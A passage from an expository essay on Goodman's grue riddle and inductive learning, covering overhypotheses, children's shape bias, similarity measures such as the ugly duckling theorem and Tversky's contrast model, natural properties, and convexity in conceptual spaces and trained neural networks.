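The learner would have learned nothing about uniformity by drawing a single marble from each of the other bags, since each marble is equally likely to be black or white whatever the value of α. Kemp and colleagues found the same in their full model, which allows α to take any positive value. Given 64 marbles in total, their learner became most confident that bags are uniform when it saw two from each of 32 bags.

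They compared the full model with people's answers in a 1983 study by Richard Nisbett and colleagues. The participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an island tribe, the Barratos. They concluded that most Barratos were brown but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, and often explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight. The researchers gave their model 20 members from each of 20 tribes, with uniform skin colour in each tribe and obesity rates between 10% and 40%. Given one brown-skinned, obese member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of the tribe would be brown, but it needed many more cases before predicting that most were obese. A version with α and β fixed in advance could not learn from the other tribes and predicted 75% for both traits.

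### Teaching toddlers to attend to shape

Children learning English face a version of the marble problem whenever they hear a new noun. Someone points at a cup and says "cup", and the child has to work out whether the word covers things of the same shape, colour or material. By about age two, children tend to extend a new name to things of the same shape. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Smith, Jones and colleagues tested whether children learn this preference from the names they already know.

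Their first experiment had sixteen children, all about 17 months old. Eight came to seven weekly play sessions, in which an experimenter taught them four invented names, "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name belonged to two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The other eight children received no training. In the tests, the experimenter named one object and asked the child to find another with the same name among three new ones. One matched it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. A child who guessed would pick the shape match a third of the time.

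When tested on the trained names, the trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time and the untrained children 36%. A week later the experimenter tested both groups with new names for objects of new shapes. The trained children chose by shape 70% of the time and the untrained children 34%. Over eight weeks, parents reported an average of 41.4 new object names for the trained children and 13.8 for the untrained children. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

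These children had some help that the strawberry learner lacks, because they also saw negative examples. Halfway through each period of play, the experimenter brought out an object that matched one of the pair in colour and the other in texture but differed from both in shape, told the child that it was not a zup, for example, and put it away. These objects ruled out colour and texture as sufficient for the name.

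A second experiment, with 24 children, tested which parts of the training mattered. One group received the original training. Another group learned names for two pairs that matched in colour and two that matched in texture. The third played with the original same-shape pairs but heard no names for them.

| Training | Chose by the trained property for the training objects | Chose by shape for new names and new objects |
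|---|---|---|
| Names for same-shape pairs | 66% | 65% |
| Names for same-colour and same-texture pairs | 67% | 34% |
| Same-shape pairs without names | 62% | 32% |

All three groups learned what the training objects had in common, but only the children who had heard names for same-shape pairs applied what they learned to new objects. That group's vocabulary of object names also grew faster at home. Parents imitating the training is unlikely to explain this growth, because the parents in the colour and texture group had watched similar naming sessions.

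The model of Kemp and colleagues reproduces the preference for shape when given the same training objects, but not the result when the objects were not named. It predicts that children will do just as well without names as long as they understand which objects belong together. The researchers suggest that the children may not have realised which ones did. If so, the names showed them which objects belong together, just as the teacher's statement shows that the fifty photographs are of one kind.

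The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only eight children and parents supplied the vocabulary counts. *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a later paper that uses the shape bias as its example, argues that sound conclusions need one explanation that covers all the data, including differences between tasks and between children. Still, the training effect appeared in both experiments, which is good evidence that children can learn an overhypothesis from a few categories.

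### Uniform in which respect?

Smith and colleagues concluded that children may not need built-in constraints to work out what a new word refers to. In a footnote, they considered the objection that a child must already perceive that things can be alike in shape. They replied that simulated learners that did not at first divide similarity into separate dimensions could come to do so by learning categories, but they left open whether children do the same.

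The model's learner does not have to develop them, because it receives its examples already sorted by shape, colour, texture and size. Kemp and colleagues also assume that it can recognize a shape it has never seen as a kind of shape. Their variation on the marbles example shows how much the learner's predictions depend on the categories it is given. The black bags and white bags fit the overhypothesis that every bag is uniform in colour just as well as the overhypothesis that every bag is either all black or all white. If a learner draws a green marble from a new bag, it can use the first overhypothesis to predict that the rest are green, but the second gives it no basis for a prediction.

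"Grue" causes the same trouble here as it did with the emeralds. Suppose the marbles are green and blue instead of black and white, and two learners each draw matching pairs from five bags before *t*. One sorts the marbles into green and blue, the other into grue and bleen. Both end up with the same piles, so they calculate the same odds that bags are uniform. Each then draws one green marble from a new bag, also before *t*, and predicts the next marble, which will be drawn after *t*. The first learner gives a probability of 0.93 that it will be green, while the second gives the same probability that it will be grue, which for that marble means blue.

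Learning an overhypothesis removes one prior choice, since nobody has to tell the learner in advance that bags are uniform or that shape matters for names. But someone still has to choose the predicates used to state the overhypothesis. Adding another level would let the learner discover which properties tend to be uniform, but only among properties it can already represent. Kemp and colleagues accept that someone must supply the expectations at the top, and hope to make them simple enough that nobody objects. But "expect uniformity in grue and bleen" is as simple for someone who starts with those words as "expect uniformity in colour" is for an English speaker.

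### Fodor and Putnam on what must be innate

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that this regress must end in something inborn. In October 1975, at a debate between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky at Royaumont, France, he argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, as the debate's organiser recalls in *Reflections on Piaget* (Piattelli Palmarini, 2019). The linguistics blog post *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* (Faculty of Language, 2014) sets out his reasoning. Theories of learning describe how experience makes a learner accept some hypotheses and reject others. The learner must already have the concepts in those hypotheses and already treat some predicates as projectible, so induction cannot be the source of either. Fodor concluded that experience only selects among innately available concepts.

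Hilary Putnam, who also contributed to the published debate, denied that Goodman's riddle proves an innate ordering of hypotheses. Goodman's own answer relied on the record of how people have used words in past predictions, which changes as they make new ones. A person who prefers "green" to "grue" today may have learned to do so from a community that has used "green" in its predictions for centuries.

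This is a good reply for adults, but it does not explain the earliest projections, which people or their ancestors made before there was any record. Fodor is right that those projections needed a preference that induction had not supplied. W. V. O. Quine, for example, thought that people are born with a sense of similarity. But a sense of similarity that makes a child expect green things to stay green is much more limited than an inborn ranking of every hypothesis the child will ever consider.

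Fodor's claim about concepts is also weaker than it sounds. The blog Faculty of Language defends it as close to a tautology, and says the real disagreement between rationalists and empiricists is about how rich the inborn stock of concepts is. Kemp and colleagues point out that "hypothesis space" can mean either the hypotheses a learner considers now or all those it could reach given every possible course of experience. If Fodor's claim is about what a learner could reach, it means only that people are born able to acquire whatever concepts they later acquire. A commenter on the post objected that being able to acquire a concept is different from having it, since Louis XIV could presumably have acquired the concept of a smartphone but did not have it.

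## Luggage, ducklings and the measurement of similarity

A child born with a sense of similarity seems to have an easy answer to the riddle. Green emeralds look alike and a blue one looks different, so the next stone will be more like the examined ones if it is green. The reason for preferring "green" would then lie in the stones and not in the history of the word. The strawberry learner could likewise accept any photograph that is similar enough to the fifty.

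Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) makes seven objections to the way philosophers use similarity, which he called "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". The fifth objection is that similarity does not explain how people make predictions, and the seventh is that nobody can measure it by counting shared properties.

### The next point on the graph

Goodman wrote that, whatever happens, the future will be like the past in some way. To show how little this helps us predict what will happen, he imagined a scientist who measures two quantities, such as the temperature and conductivity of a material, and finds that the results fall on a straight line. A new point would resemble the earlier ones if it fell on the same line. But a point far above the line would also resemble them, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points.

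For example, suppose the first three measurements are *y* = 2 at *x* = 1, *y* = 4 at *x* = 2 and *y* = 6 at *x* = 3. All three lie on the straight line *y* = 2*x*, and also on every curve of the form

*y* = 2*x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3),

whatever number *c* is, because the last term is zero at each of the three points. At *x* = 4 the formula gives 8 + 6*c*. The straight line, with *c* = 0, predicts 8, while *c* = 2 predicts 20 and *c* = −1 predicts 2. More measurements do not help, since each one only adds another bracket to the formula.

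Most scientists would expect 8, and a preference for straight lines is often sensible. But scientists have to add that preference to the principle that the future will resemble the past, because the principle doesn't favor one curve over another. Whether a law looks straight also depends on the quantities plotted. The distance a stone has fallen makes a curve when plotted against time and a straight line when plotted against the square of the time.

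Goodman suspected that people's inductive practice may supply their standards of similarity, the reverse of the usual explanation. On this view, green emeralds seem alike in the way that matters partly because people have projected "green" for so long. Appealing to similarity would then reveal no difference between "green" and "grue" beyond entrenchment. Goodman did not argue for this at length, and it fits colours poorly if Quine was right that people have an inborn sense of similarity.

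### Counting shared properties

The seventh objection concerns attempts to make similarity precise. As with the strawberry photographs, any two things are similar if one shared property is enough, and no two are if they must share every property. Goodman showed that measuring similarity by the number of shared properties also fails, because any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two.

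He treated a property as a class of things, so that to be green is to belong to the class of green things. Take a universe that contains only three stones:

- A is green, and somebody examined it before *t*.
- B is green, and nobody examined it before *t*.
- C is blue, and nobody examined it before *t*.

The three stones form seven classes with at least one member.

| Class | A description of its members |
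|---|---|
| A | green and examined before *t* |
| B | green and not examined before *t* |
| C | blue |
| A, B | green |
| A, C | grue |
| B, C | not examined before *t* |
| A, B, C | stone |

A and B share two classes, the green things and the stones. A and C also share two, the grue things and the stones. B and C share two classes as well. By this count, A, the examined green emerald, is no more similar to B, which is also green, than to C, which is blue.

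Now add a fourth stone, D, which is blue and which somebody examined before *t*. Each of the four stones can be in a class or out of it, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 15 without the empty class. Every pair shares four of them:

| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| A and B | AB (green), ABC, ABD, ABCD |
| A and C | AC (grue), ABC, ACD, ABCD |
| A and D | AD (examined before *t*), ABD, ACD, ABCD |
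| B and C | BC (not examined before *t*), ABC, BCD, ABCD |
| B and D | BD (bleen), ABD, BCD, ABCD |
| C and D | CD (blue), ACD, BCD, ABCD |

The same reasoning works for any number of things, *n*. A class that contains both members of a pair may include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2 things, so 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ − 1 classes contain both. Among ten things, every pair shares 256 of 1,023 properties. Goodman added that in an infinite universe, all these numbers are infinite and equal.

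Each member of a pair also has 2ⁿ⁻² properties that the other lacks, so the shared properties are always one third of the properties that at least one of the two has. For the four stones, this is 4 out of 12.

### The ugly duckling

The physicist Satosi Watanabe reached the same result without assuming that every class is a property. Someone could object to that assumption on the grounds that most of these classes are not real properties. Nobody would ordinarily mention, for example, that A, B and C are alike in being "green or not examined before *t*". Watanabe started instead from predicates and the words "and", "or" and "not". He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story. If similarity depends on how many predicates two things share, an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

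Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), sets out the proof and what it assumes:

- If a predicate is on the list, so is its negation, and if two predicates are on the list, so are their combinations with "and" and "or".
- Predicates that necessarily apply to the same things, such as "triangular" and "trilateral", count as one.
- The two things under comparison differ in at least one predicate on the list.
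- If the list is infinite, "and" and "or" can also join infinitely many predicates, and the usual laws of logic still hold for the results.

Suppose the list starts with just "white" and "swan". There are then four complete descriptions a bird can meet: white swan, swan that is not white, white bird that is not a swan, and bird that is neither. Every other predicate on the list amounts to a choice among these four. For example, "swan" allows the first two and excludes the others. There are 2⁴ = 16 such choices, including the one that allows none of the four, and the counting goes as it did for the stones. Here are the predicates that a white swan, a grey cygnet and a yellow duckling share:

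| Pair | Shared predicates |
|---|---|
| Swan and cygnet | swan; swan or white; swan or not white; white or not white |
| Cygnet and duckling | not white; swan or not white; not white or not a swan; white or not white |
| Swan and duckling | white if and only if a swan; white or not a swan; swan or not white; white or not white |

Each pair of birds shares four predicates. Adding a third starting predicate, such as "hatched first", would give eight complete descriptions and 256 predicates. Any two birds with different descriptions would share 64 of those predicates.

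The odd predicate in the last row, "white if and only if a swan", has the same structure as "grue". If every stone is either green or blue, a stone is grue exactly when it is "green if and only if examined before *t*". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity and proved a general theorem that covers both.

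The theorem shows that similarity can't be a plain count of shared predicates from such a list, because that count would make swans no more like cygnets than like ducklings, which nobody accepts. A numerical measure of similarity must either use a shorter list or give some predicates more weight than others.

### Luggage and glasses

Goodman himself considered weighting shared properties by importance instead of just counting them, which would make some pairs more alike than others. He objected that importance changes with every change of context and interest.

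He illustrated this with luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the shape, size, colour and make of the bags, while the pilot cares more about their weight, and a passenger about where they are going and who owns them. Suppose there are three bags:

| | Appearance | Weight | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag 1 | black suitcase | 23 kg | Lisbon |
| Bag 2 | black suitcase | 9 kg | Oslo |
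| Bag 3 | red rucksack | 23 kg | Oslo |

Each pair of bags matches in one respect, so counting matches gives a three-way tie. Bags 1 and 2 are the most alike if only appearance matters, bags 1 and 3 if only weight matters, and bags 2 and 3 if only destination matters. None of the three people is mistaken about the bags.

In another of Goodman's examples, two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a bright red one. Someone looking at them would probably say the first two are most alike. But the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. To a thirsty person, the first and third are more alike.

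In these examples, only one respect matters at a time. A porter who has to lift bags and fit them into a hold cares about size and weight, and must decide how much difference in size makes up for a kilogram's difference in weight. *It Simply Does Not Add Up: Trouble with Overall Similarity* (Morreau, 2010) argues that nobody has had any real idea how to combine similarities and differences in several respects.

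Goodman compared similarity with motion. Saying that something moves is incomplete until we say what it moves in relation to, and saying that two things are similar is incomplete until we say in what respect. But once we name the respect, the word "similar" adds nothing, since to say that two stones are similar in being green is only to say that both are green. The easy reply to the riddle does not say in what respect emeralds will be similar. If it means that unexamined emeralds will be like the examined ones in being green, it repeats the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. A supporter of "grue" can equally say that they will be alike in being grue.

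### Features and their weights

A defender of similarity can accept everything Goodman said about luggage and still deny that it makes similarity useless. Speed depends on a frame of reference, and physicists still measure it. In the same way, if the context settles which properties count and how much each one counts, two things have a definite degree of similarity in that context. Goodman's argument does not show that psychologists cannot find out how context settles this, and several have tried to.

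The best-known model is in Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*. It represents each object by a set of features. If A is the set of features of object *a*, and B the set of features of object *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(A ∩ B) − α*f*(A − B) − β*f*(B − A).

Here A ∩ B is the set of features the two objects share, A − B the set that only *a* has, and B − A the set that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is. The non-negative numbers θ, α and β set how much each of these three sets matters, in that order. Tversky called this the contrast model.

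Capital letters make a simple example if their features are straight strokes, all equally prominent. E has four strokes, F has three of the same four, and I has only the upright. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, because they share three strokes and E has one that F lacks. The similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, and the similarity of E to I is only 1 − (0.8 × 3) = −1.4.

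In this model, F can therefore be more like E than E is like F. Tversky found the same asymmetry when people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. This asymmetry is hard to represent in models that treat similarity as closeness in a space, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

Tversky also showed how context can change the weights. He asked one group of 35 people which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria. He asked a second group the same question with Norway in place of Poland.

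| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

He proposed that features become more prominent when they help to sort the items at hand. Poland and Hungary were both communist countries at the time, so with Poland on the list, people tended to put Austria with Sweden. When Norway was on the list instead, they tended to put Sweden with Norway and Austria with its neighbour Hungary. The shift for Austria was larger than usual. Across twenty such sets, the average shift was only 9 percentage points, though it was generally in the direction he had predicted.

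These results support the defender of similarity, because they show that psychologists can predict how similarity depends on context. But to compute *S* someone must first supply the features, their prominence and the three numbers. Tversky acknowledged that people select a short list of relevant features from everything they know about an object, and that the feature sets in his model result from this selection. In a study of vehicles, he obtained the features by asking people to list them. Similarity ratings correlated with the model at 0.72 when every listed feature counted equally, and at 0.87 with a measure that took into account how many people had mentioned each feature. People who share a language and a way of life evidently supply similar lists. None of them would list "grue", but the formula would work equally well with a list that included it.

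Shanon (1988), in *On the similarity of features*, objected that people identify features by judging similarity. To list "red" as a feature that two apples share, someone must already have treated two slightly different reds as the same. If so, people can't work out what is similar by starting from features.

One response is to treat similarity as basic rather than explain it by shared predicates. Olson, in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, argues for such a view and takes Goodman's riddle as a proof that the opposite view fails. A kind could then be a group of things that are all alike. Goodman's sixth objection is that every two things in a group can be alike without all of them sharing a property. Suppose one disc is half red and half blue, a second half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is on all three. A learner who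 knows only which pairs are alike will group the three discs together and cannot tell that they have no colour in common.

### Respects that the comparison supplies

In Tversky's model the features are fixed before the comparison starts, but Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argued in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that the comparison helps determine them. In their first experiment, 24 students described what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. One drawing could be seen as having either three or four prongs. Students tended to describe it as having three when it appeared next to a clearly three-pronged object, and four when it appeared next to a four-pronged one. Across all the ambiguous drawings, descriptions that fitted the neighbouring drawing outnumbered those that did not by about three to one.

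In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words on a scale from 1 to 9. When they rated each pair separately, "sunrise" was less similar to "sunset" (4.6) than to "sunbeam" (5.2). When all three words were on the screen together, the order reversed (6.4 for "sunset" and 5.1 for "sunbeam"). The researchers suggested that seeing two opposites alone draws attention to the one way they differ, and that a third word brings out what they share. Only two of the eight sets with opposites showed a full reversal, but on average the ratings for opposites rose by one point when the third word was present, compared with 0.3 for the other pairs.

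Goodman described similarity as a chameleon. Medin and colleagues concluded that it is more like two chameleons yoked together, because it changes a great deal but each item limits what the other can contribute. They also answered Goodman's claim that "similar" is superfluous once someone has named the respect in which two things are similar. People often call two things similar because they do *not* want to name all the respects. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal called a quagga is similar to a zebra will probably expect it to have hooves, although nobody mentioned them. The researchers had no data on this example, but it describes a real use of the word that involves induction.

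This use depends on a listener who already knows which properties of zebras usually occur together. More generally, the account of Medin and colleagues requires two items to compare, a stock of properties the person can notice in them, and a process that matches the parts of one to the parts of the other. They admitted that existing models of this process did not specify well how new features are constructed. They also thought that, for more complex categories, the constraints that determine the respects in which things are compared might provide most of the explanation.

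Even a settled measure of similarity may not tell a learner what belongs to a kind. In a 1989 experiment by Lance Rips, which Medin and colleagues discuss, people imagined an object three inches across. They judged it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas vary in size and quarters do not. A belief about how much a kind varies is an overhypothesis of the sort Goodman illustrated with bags of marbles. The strawberry learner would need to know how much strawberries vary before deciding how similar a new photograph must be to the fifty.

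### A shorter list or a weighted one

Psychologists can take the features from the people they study, but philosophers who want similarity to be a fact about the things themselves cannot. Many of these philosophers have tried to avoid the conclusion of the ugly duckling theorem by counting fewer properties. Blumson argues that several ways of doing this fail.

Removing every predicate that applies to nothing makes no difference, because no two things share such a predicate. Keeping only complete descriptions, such as "white swan", removes too much, because each thing then has exactly one property and things that differ share none. A list of properties from fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, leaves out most of the ways ordinary objects resemble each other.

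The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a list between these extremes. It has no negative properties and no properties formed with "or", but if something has two properties on the list, their combination with "and" is on the list too. Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that this list also fails, because its rules leave each thing with at most one property, so any two different things have a similarity of zero. Suppose a ball is red and round, and both properties are on the list. Then "red and round" is on it as well. But "red" is equivalent to "red, or red and round", which joins two different listed properties with "or", so the rule against "or" removes "red". The same argument removes "round". The argument relies on counting equivalent predicates as one property, which Armstrong also accepted.

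Blumson's own solution is to keep the full list of properties and weight them. Giving a property zero weight has the same effect as removing it, so weighting can do anything a shorter list can. For the four stones, suppose "green" and "blue" each have a weight of one and every other property has a weight of zero. If similarity is the weight of the shared properties divided by the weight of all the properties that either stone has, then A and B have a similarity of 1, and A and C have a similarity of 0. Giving the weight to "grue" and "bleen" instead reverses the results.

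He puts some limits on the weights. He defines the weight of a predicate as one minus its peculiarity. Peculiarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest for predicates true of everything. If two predicates exclude each other, the predicate formed by joining them with "or" must have a peculiarity at least as great as the sum of theirs. A predicate formed with "and" therefore never weighs less than its parts, and one formed with "or" never weighs more. The rule also rightly allows "red or orange" to weigh more than "yellow or purple", since red and orange things look more alike.

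These conditions rule out the equal weights that caused the trouble, but they do not favour "green" over "grue". Each of the two joins a pair of narrower predicates with "or", one for things examined before *t* and one for all other things. If each narrower predicate has a peculiarity of 0.1, "green" and "grue" must each have a peculiarity of at least 0.2. Giving "green" 0.2 and "grue" 0.4 satisfies the rule and makes their weights 0.8 and 0.6. Swapping the numbers for "green" and "grue", and also those for "blue" and "bleen", satisfies it equally well.

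A theory of similarity doesn't have to assign weights to different respects. *A moderate theory of overall resemblance* (Marshall, 2024) holds that A is at least as similar to C as B is only if A resembles C at least as closely as B does in every genuine respect. This avoids the problem of combining respects but leaves many comparisons undecided. If appearance, weight and destination are all genuine respects, neither bag 2 nor bag 3 is at least as similar to bag 1 as the other is. The theory still needs a list of the genuine respects, and a supporter of "grue" would dispute that list.

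Blumson leaves open where the weights come from. Goodman thought they could only reflect importance to someone, in which case they change with the person comparing. David Lewis thought some properties are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's interests. If Lewis was right, green emeralds really are more alike than grue ones, and the easy reply to the riddle was correct but incomplete.

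## Red circles, pink ellipses and natural properties

If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to a red circle, the animal will later respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. W. V. O. Quine used this example in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) to argue that every learner starts with some sense of which things are alike. His reason, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, was that without some "prior spacing of qualities" nobody could acquire a habit, because "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different".

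The ugly duckling theorem describes a situation in which every pair of things shares the same number of predicates, so counting shared predicates makes no pair more similar than any other. A red circle never looks exactly the same twice, because the light or the angle will have changed. Rewarding an animal for responding to the circle can affect what it does next time only if it already treats the second view of the circle as more similar to the first than a blue triangle is. Later training can change how similar the animal treats things as being. For example, an experimenter could reward ellipses but not circles until the animal tells them apart. But the animal has to carry over what it learned from one ellipse to the next, so this training also depends on the animal already treating some things as more similar than others.

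Scholz (2024) reports in *Conceptual Spaces* that Quine held two green emeralds to be more similar than two grue emeralds when one of the grue pair is green and the other blue. Quine thought that similarity and kind were one notion, but he could not define it. The course handout *Natural kinds* (2016) explains part of the difficulty. If red things form a kind, its members can still differ in shape, size and everything else except colour. A tomato, for example, is in most ways more like a lime than a fire engine, so overall similarity does not pick out the members of the kind.

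### Why the inborn spacing works

Quine asked why the groupings that people find obvious match the regularities in nature, not why nature has regularities at all. His answer was natural selection. Creatures that are always wrong in their inductions, he wrote, have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". An ancestor who grouped berries by colour would have eaten better than one who grouped them by their distance from the nearest stone, and people inherited the more useful way of grouping.

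Biologists used induction to establish the theory of evolution, so the argument is circular if it is meant to justify induction from nothing. Quine accepted this and, like Goodman, thought that nobody could ask for a justification from outside science.

Quine also regarded the inborn spacing as only a starting point. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes a move from the animal sense of similarity to one that depends on scientific theory. A dolphin looks like a fish, but zoologists group it with the mammals. Quine expected a mature science to stop using similarity altogether. One of his examples was solubility. Before anyone understood the chemistry, people could say only that an undissolved lump of sugar was of the same kind as the lumps that had dissolved. A chemist can instead describe the sugar's molecular structure.

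The evolutionary reply is limited because selection rewarded predictions only in past conditions, and rival spacings may have given the same predictions in all of them. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this was nearly always over the sea, so "towards the light" and "towards the sea" led hatchlings the same way for millions of years. Hotels behind a beach can make the horizon brighter on the landward side, and many hatchlings then crawl inland.

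"Green" and "grue" have applied to the same things in every case so far. If *t* is the start of 2030, an ancestor with a grue spacing would have picked the same fruit as one with a green spacing and left as many children. A defender of Quine can answer that a grue spacing needs a clock in the nervous system, which mutation is very unlikely to produce. This explains well why people have the green spacing, but it gives no reason to expect that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green.

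Selection can also favour bad predictions. Scholz discusses the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie's example of a hiker, who is much safer mistaking a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder. A tendency to see animals everywhere could therefore spread even though it is usually wrong.

### Lewis's natural properties

Quine's spacing belongs to the learner, whereas David Lewis's 1983 article "New Work for a Theory of Universals" locates the difference between good and bad predicates in the world. In a loose sense, every class of things, however arbitrary, corresponds to a property. Lewis held that a small minority of these properties are perfectly natural. Things that share one really are alike in some respect, and mass and charge are likely examples. In a 1986 book he added that other properties are natural to a degree that depends on how simply they can be defined in terms of the perfectly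 natural ones.

This would break the symmetry Goodman found between the two vocabularies, because one of them would be the correct starting point. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium make the crystal absorb only some wavelengths of light. A definition of "grue" in those terms would need separate accounts of green, of blue, and of what it is to examine a stone before a certain date.

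If Lewis is right, "green" is a better predicate than "grue" for any learner, whether a person, a baboon or a machine. He rejected the idea that human psychology makes some properties more natural than others. On his view, a community that had always used "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue" would have a worse vocabulary, even if its members never found out.

However, "green" is some distance from perfectly natural, because surfaces that look green to people have many different physical structures. Lewis's ranking does not set a threshold for how natural a predicate must be before people may project it. The strawberry learner would need to know whether "strawberry" is more natural than "fruit", and whether the teacher had chosen the most natural kind available.

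Showing that a property is natural does not yet show that it is projectible. Even if emeralds are alike in being green, we need a further argument to show that they will go on being alike in natural respects. Scholz offers such an argument. People can send rockets to Mars and vaccinate against polio, and Scholz takes the best explanation to be that many of their concepts capture the structure of nature. This reasonably explains past success, but it faces the objection that no evidence could show which properties are natural. Titelbaum's proof makes that objection precise.

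### Convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors wanted a test of naturalness that researchers could apply to actual minds. In a 1990 article he proposed that people represent qualities as positions in a conceptual space, where the distance between two things shows how different they seem. The dimensions of the colour space are hue, saturation and brightness. A property is a region of such a space, and it is natural only if the region is convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its points. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several spaces, including those for colour, shape and taste.

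A numerical example shows how the test separates "green" from "grue". Suppose that *t* is the start of 2030 and that hue is measured in degrees round a colour circle, with green from 90 to 180 and blue from 180 to 270. A second axis gives the date when somebody first examines a stone. "Green" is a straight band that covers the same hues at every date. "Grue" covers the green hues until 2030 and the blue ones afterwards, so its region has a step.

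We can redraw the hue axis by keeping each hue *h* the same for stones first examined before 2030 and replacing it with 360 − *h* for later stones, which swaps the green hues with the blue ones. The table shows the midpoint between two green stones and the midpoint between two grue stones.

| Hue axis | The pair | Halfway point | Does it have the same property as the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Green: 130 in 2028 and 150 in 2034 | 140 in 2031 | yes, it is green |
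| Ordinary | Grue: 130 in 2028 and 210 in 2034 | 170 in 2031 | no, it is green and so not grue |
| Redrawn | The same green stones, now at 130 and 210 | 170 in 2031 (ordinary hue 190) | no, it is blue |
| Redrawn | The same grue stones, now at 130 and 150 | 140 in 2031 (ordinary hue 220) | yes, it is blue and so grue |

On the redrawn axis, "grue" is the straight band and "green" has the step. Täljedal makes this objection in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility* and draws a complete colour circle for the rival space, with invented colours such as "yellet" and "violow". Grue lies between bleen and yellet at every date, so the rival circle is as orderly as the ordinary one.

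Gärdenfors conceded that it is "not difficult to construct a conceptual space" in which "grue" is convex, but replied that legitimate spaces use natural dimensions and that predicates like Goodman's do not count as natural. Täljedal points out that this answer does not depend on convexity. The choice of axes excludes "grue" before anyone checks whether a region is convex.

Täljedal also argues that some projectible predicates are not convex. People rightly expect all human beings to be mortal, but on a graph of "alive" and "dead" against time, a mortal life has a step in it, as "grue" does. "Fragile" has a similar step on a graph of "whole" and "broken" against the force of an impact. This objection is weaker, because we can instead order glasses by the force needed to break them, and the fragile ones then form a convex region at the low end of the scale. But this defence relies on choosing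 a better axis, which shows how much convexity depends on that choice.

Researchers usually find the axes by asking people how similar things seem and fitting a space to the answers. They can use the resulting space to predict which predicates people will project, but not to show that people are right to project them. Like Quine, Gärdenfors appealed to the way experience and evolution adapt a creature's concepts to its surroundings. Scholz concludes that this adaptation justifies the concepts only by their past success, and notes that the concept "ghost" is presumably convex too.

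A learner that sees only positive examples can use convexity to fill in the cases between them. If two of the fifty photographs show a small strawberry and a large one, a medium-sized strawberry should belong as well. But convexity does not determine how far the kind extends beyond the examples, because "ripe strawberry", "strawberry" and "fruit" could all be convex regions that contain the fifty.

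### Convexity in trained networks

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, describe a test they published in 2020 of whether convex categories are easier to learn. They generated artificial colour vocabularies, each dividing the visible colours into seven categories, and trained neural networks to put colours into the right category. They measured how convex each category was by dividing the number of colours in it by the number in the smallest convex region that contained it. A category of 60 colours inside a convex region of 80 would score 0.75.

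After a fixed amount of training, the networks were more accurate on new colours when the vocabulary was more convex. Convexity predicted accuracy better than the other simple geometrical properties the researchers checked. In other experiments, human adults and baboons also learned convex rules more easily, which fits Quine's view that people share their basic sense of similarity with other animals.

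The networks, however, received each colour as a point in CIELab, a space whose designers tried to make distances match the differences people see, so human vision had shaped the inputs before training began. Many different vocabularies also satisfy convexity. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) found that networks generalized artificial vocabularies based on hue at least as well as those of real languages, and suggested that convexity may be necessary for human-like categories but is not sufficient.

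A network that learns from photographs develops its own space. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, examined whether human categories are convex in such spaces and whether the distances match human judgements of similarity. They compared three types of image network (ViT, BEiT and data2vec), each in two sizes, before and after fine-tuning, which here meant further training to sort images into named classes.

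To measure convexity, they took 100 photographs from each of 27 broad categories and linked every photograph to its ten nearest neighbours in the network's space. For any two photographs in the same category, they found the shortest route between them along these links and counted how many photographs on the route were in that category. To measure agreement with people, they used sets of three images for which people had picked the odd one out. Guessing gives 33% agreement, and people agree with each other 67% of the time.

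| Network | Convexity before and after fine-tuning | Agreement with people before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, smaller | 56.5% → 72.5% | 34.7% → 41.3% |
| ViT, larger | 58.7% → 68.3% | 34.5% → 44.5% |
| BEiT, smaller | 20.5% → 64.8% | 37.0% → 38.3% |
| BEiT, larger | 20.2% → 71.7% | 37.0% → 36.3% |
| data2vec, smaller | 40.2% → 66.3% | 41.2% → 33.8% |
| data2vec, larger | 57.7% → 71.8% | 41.8% → 35.4% |

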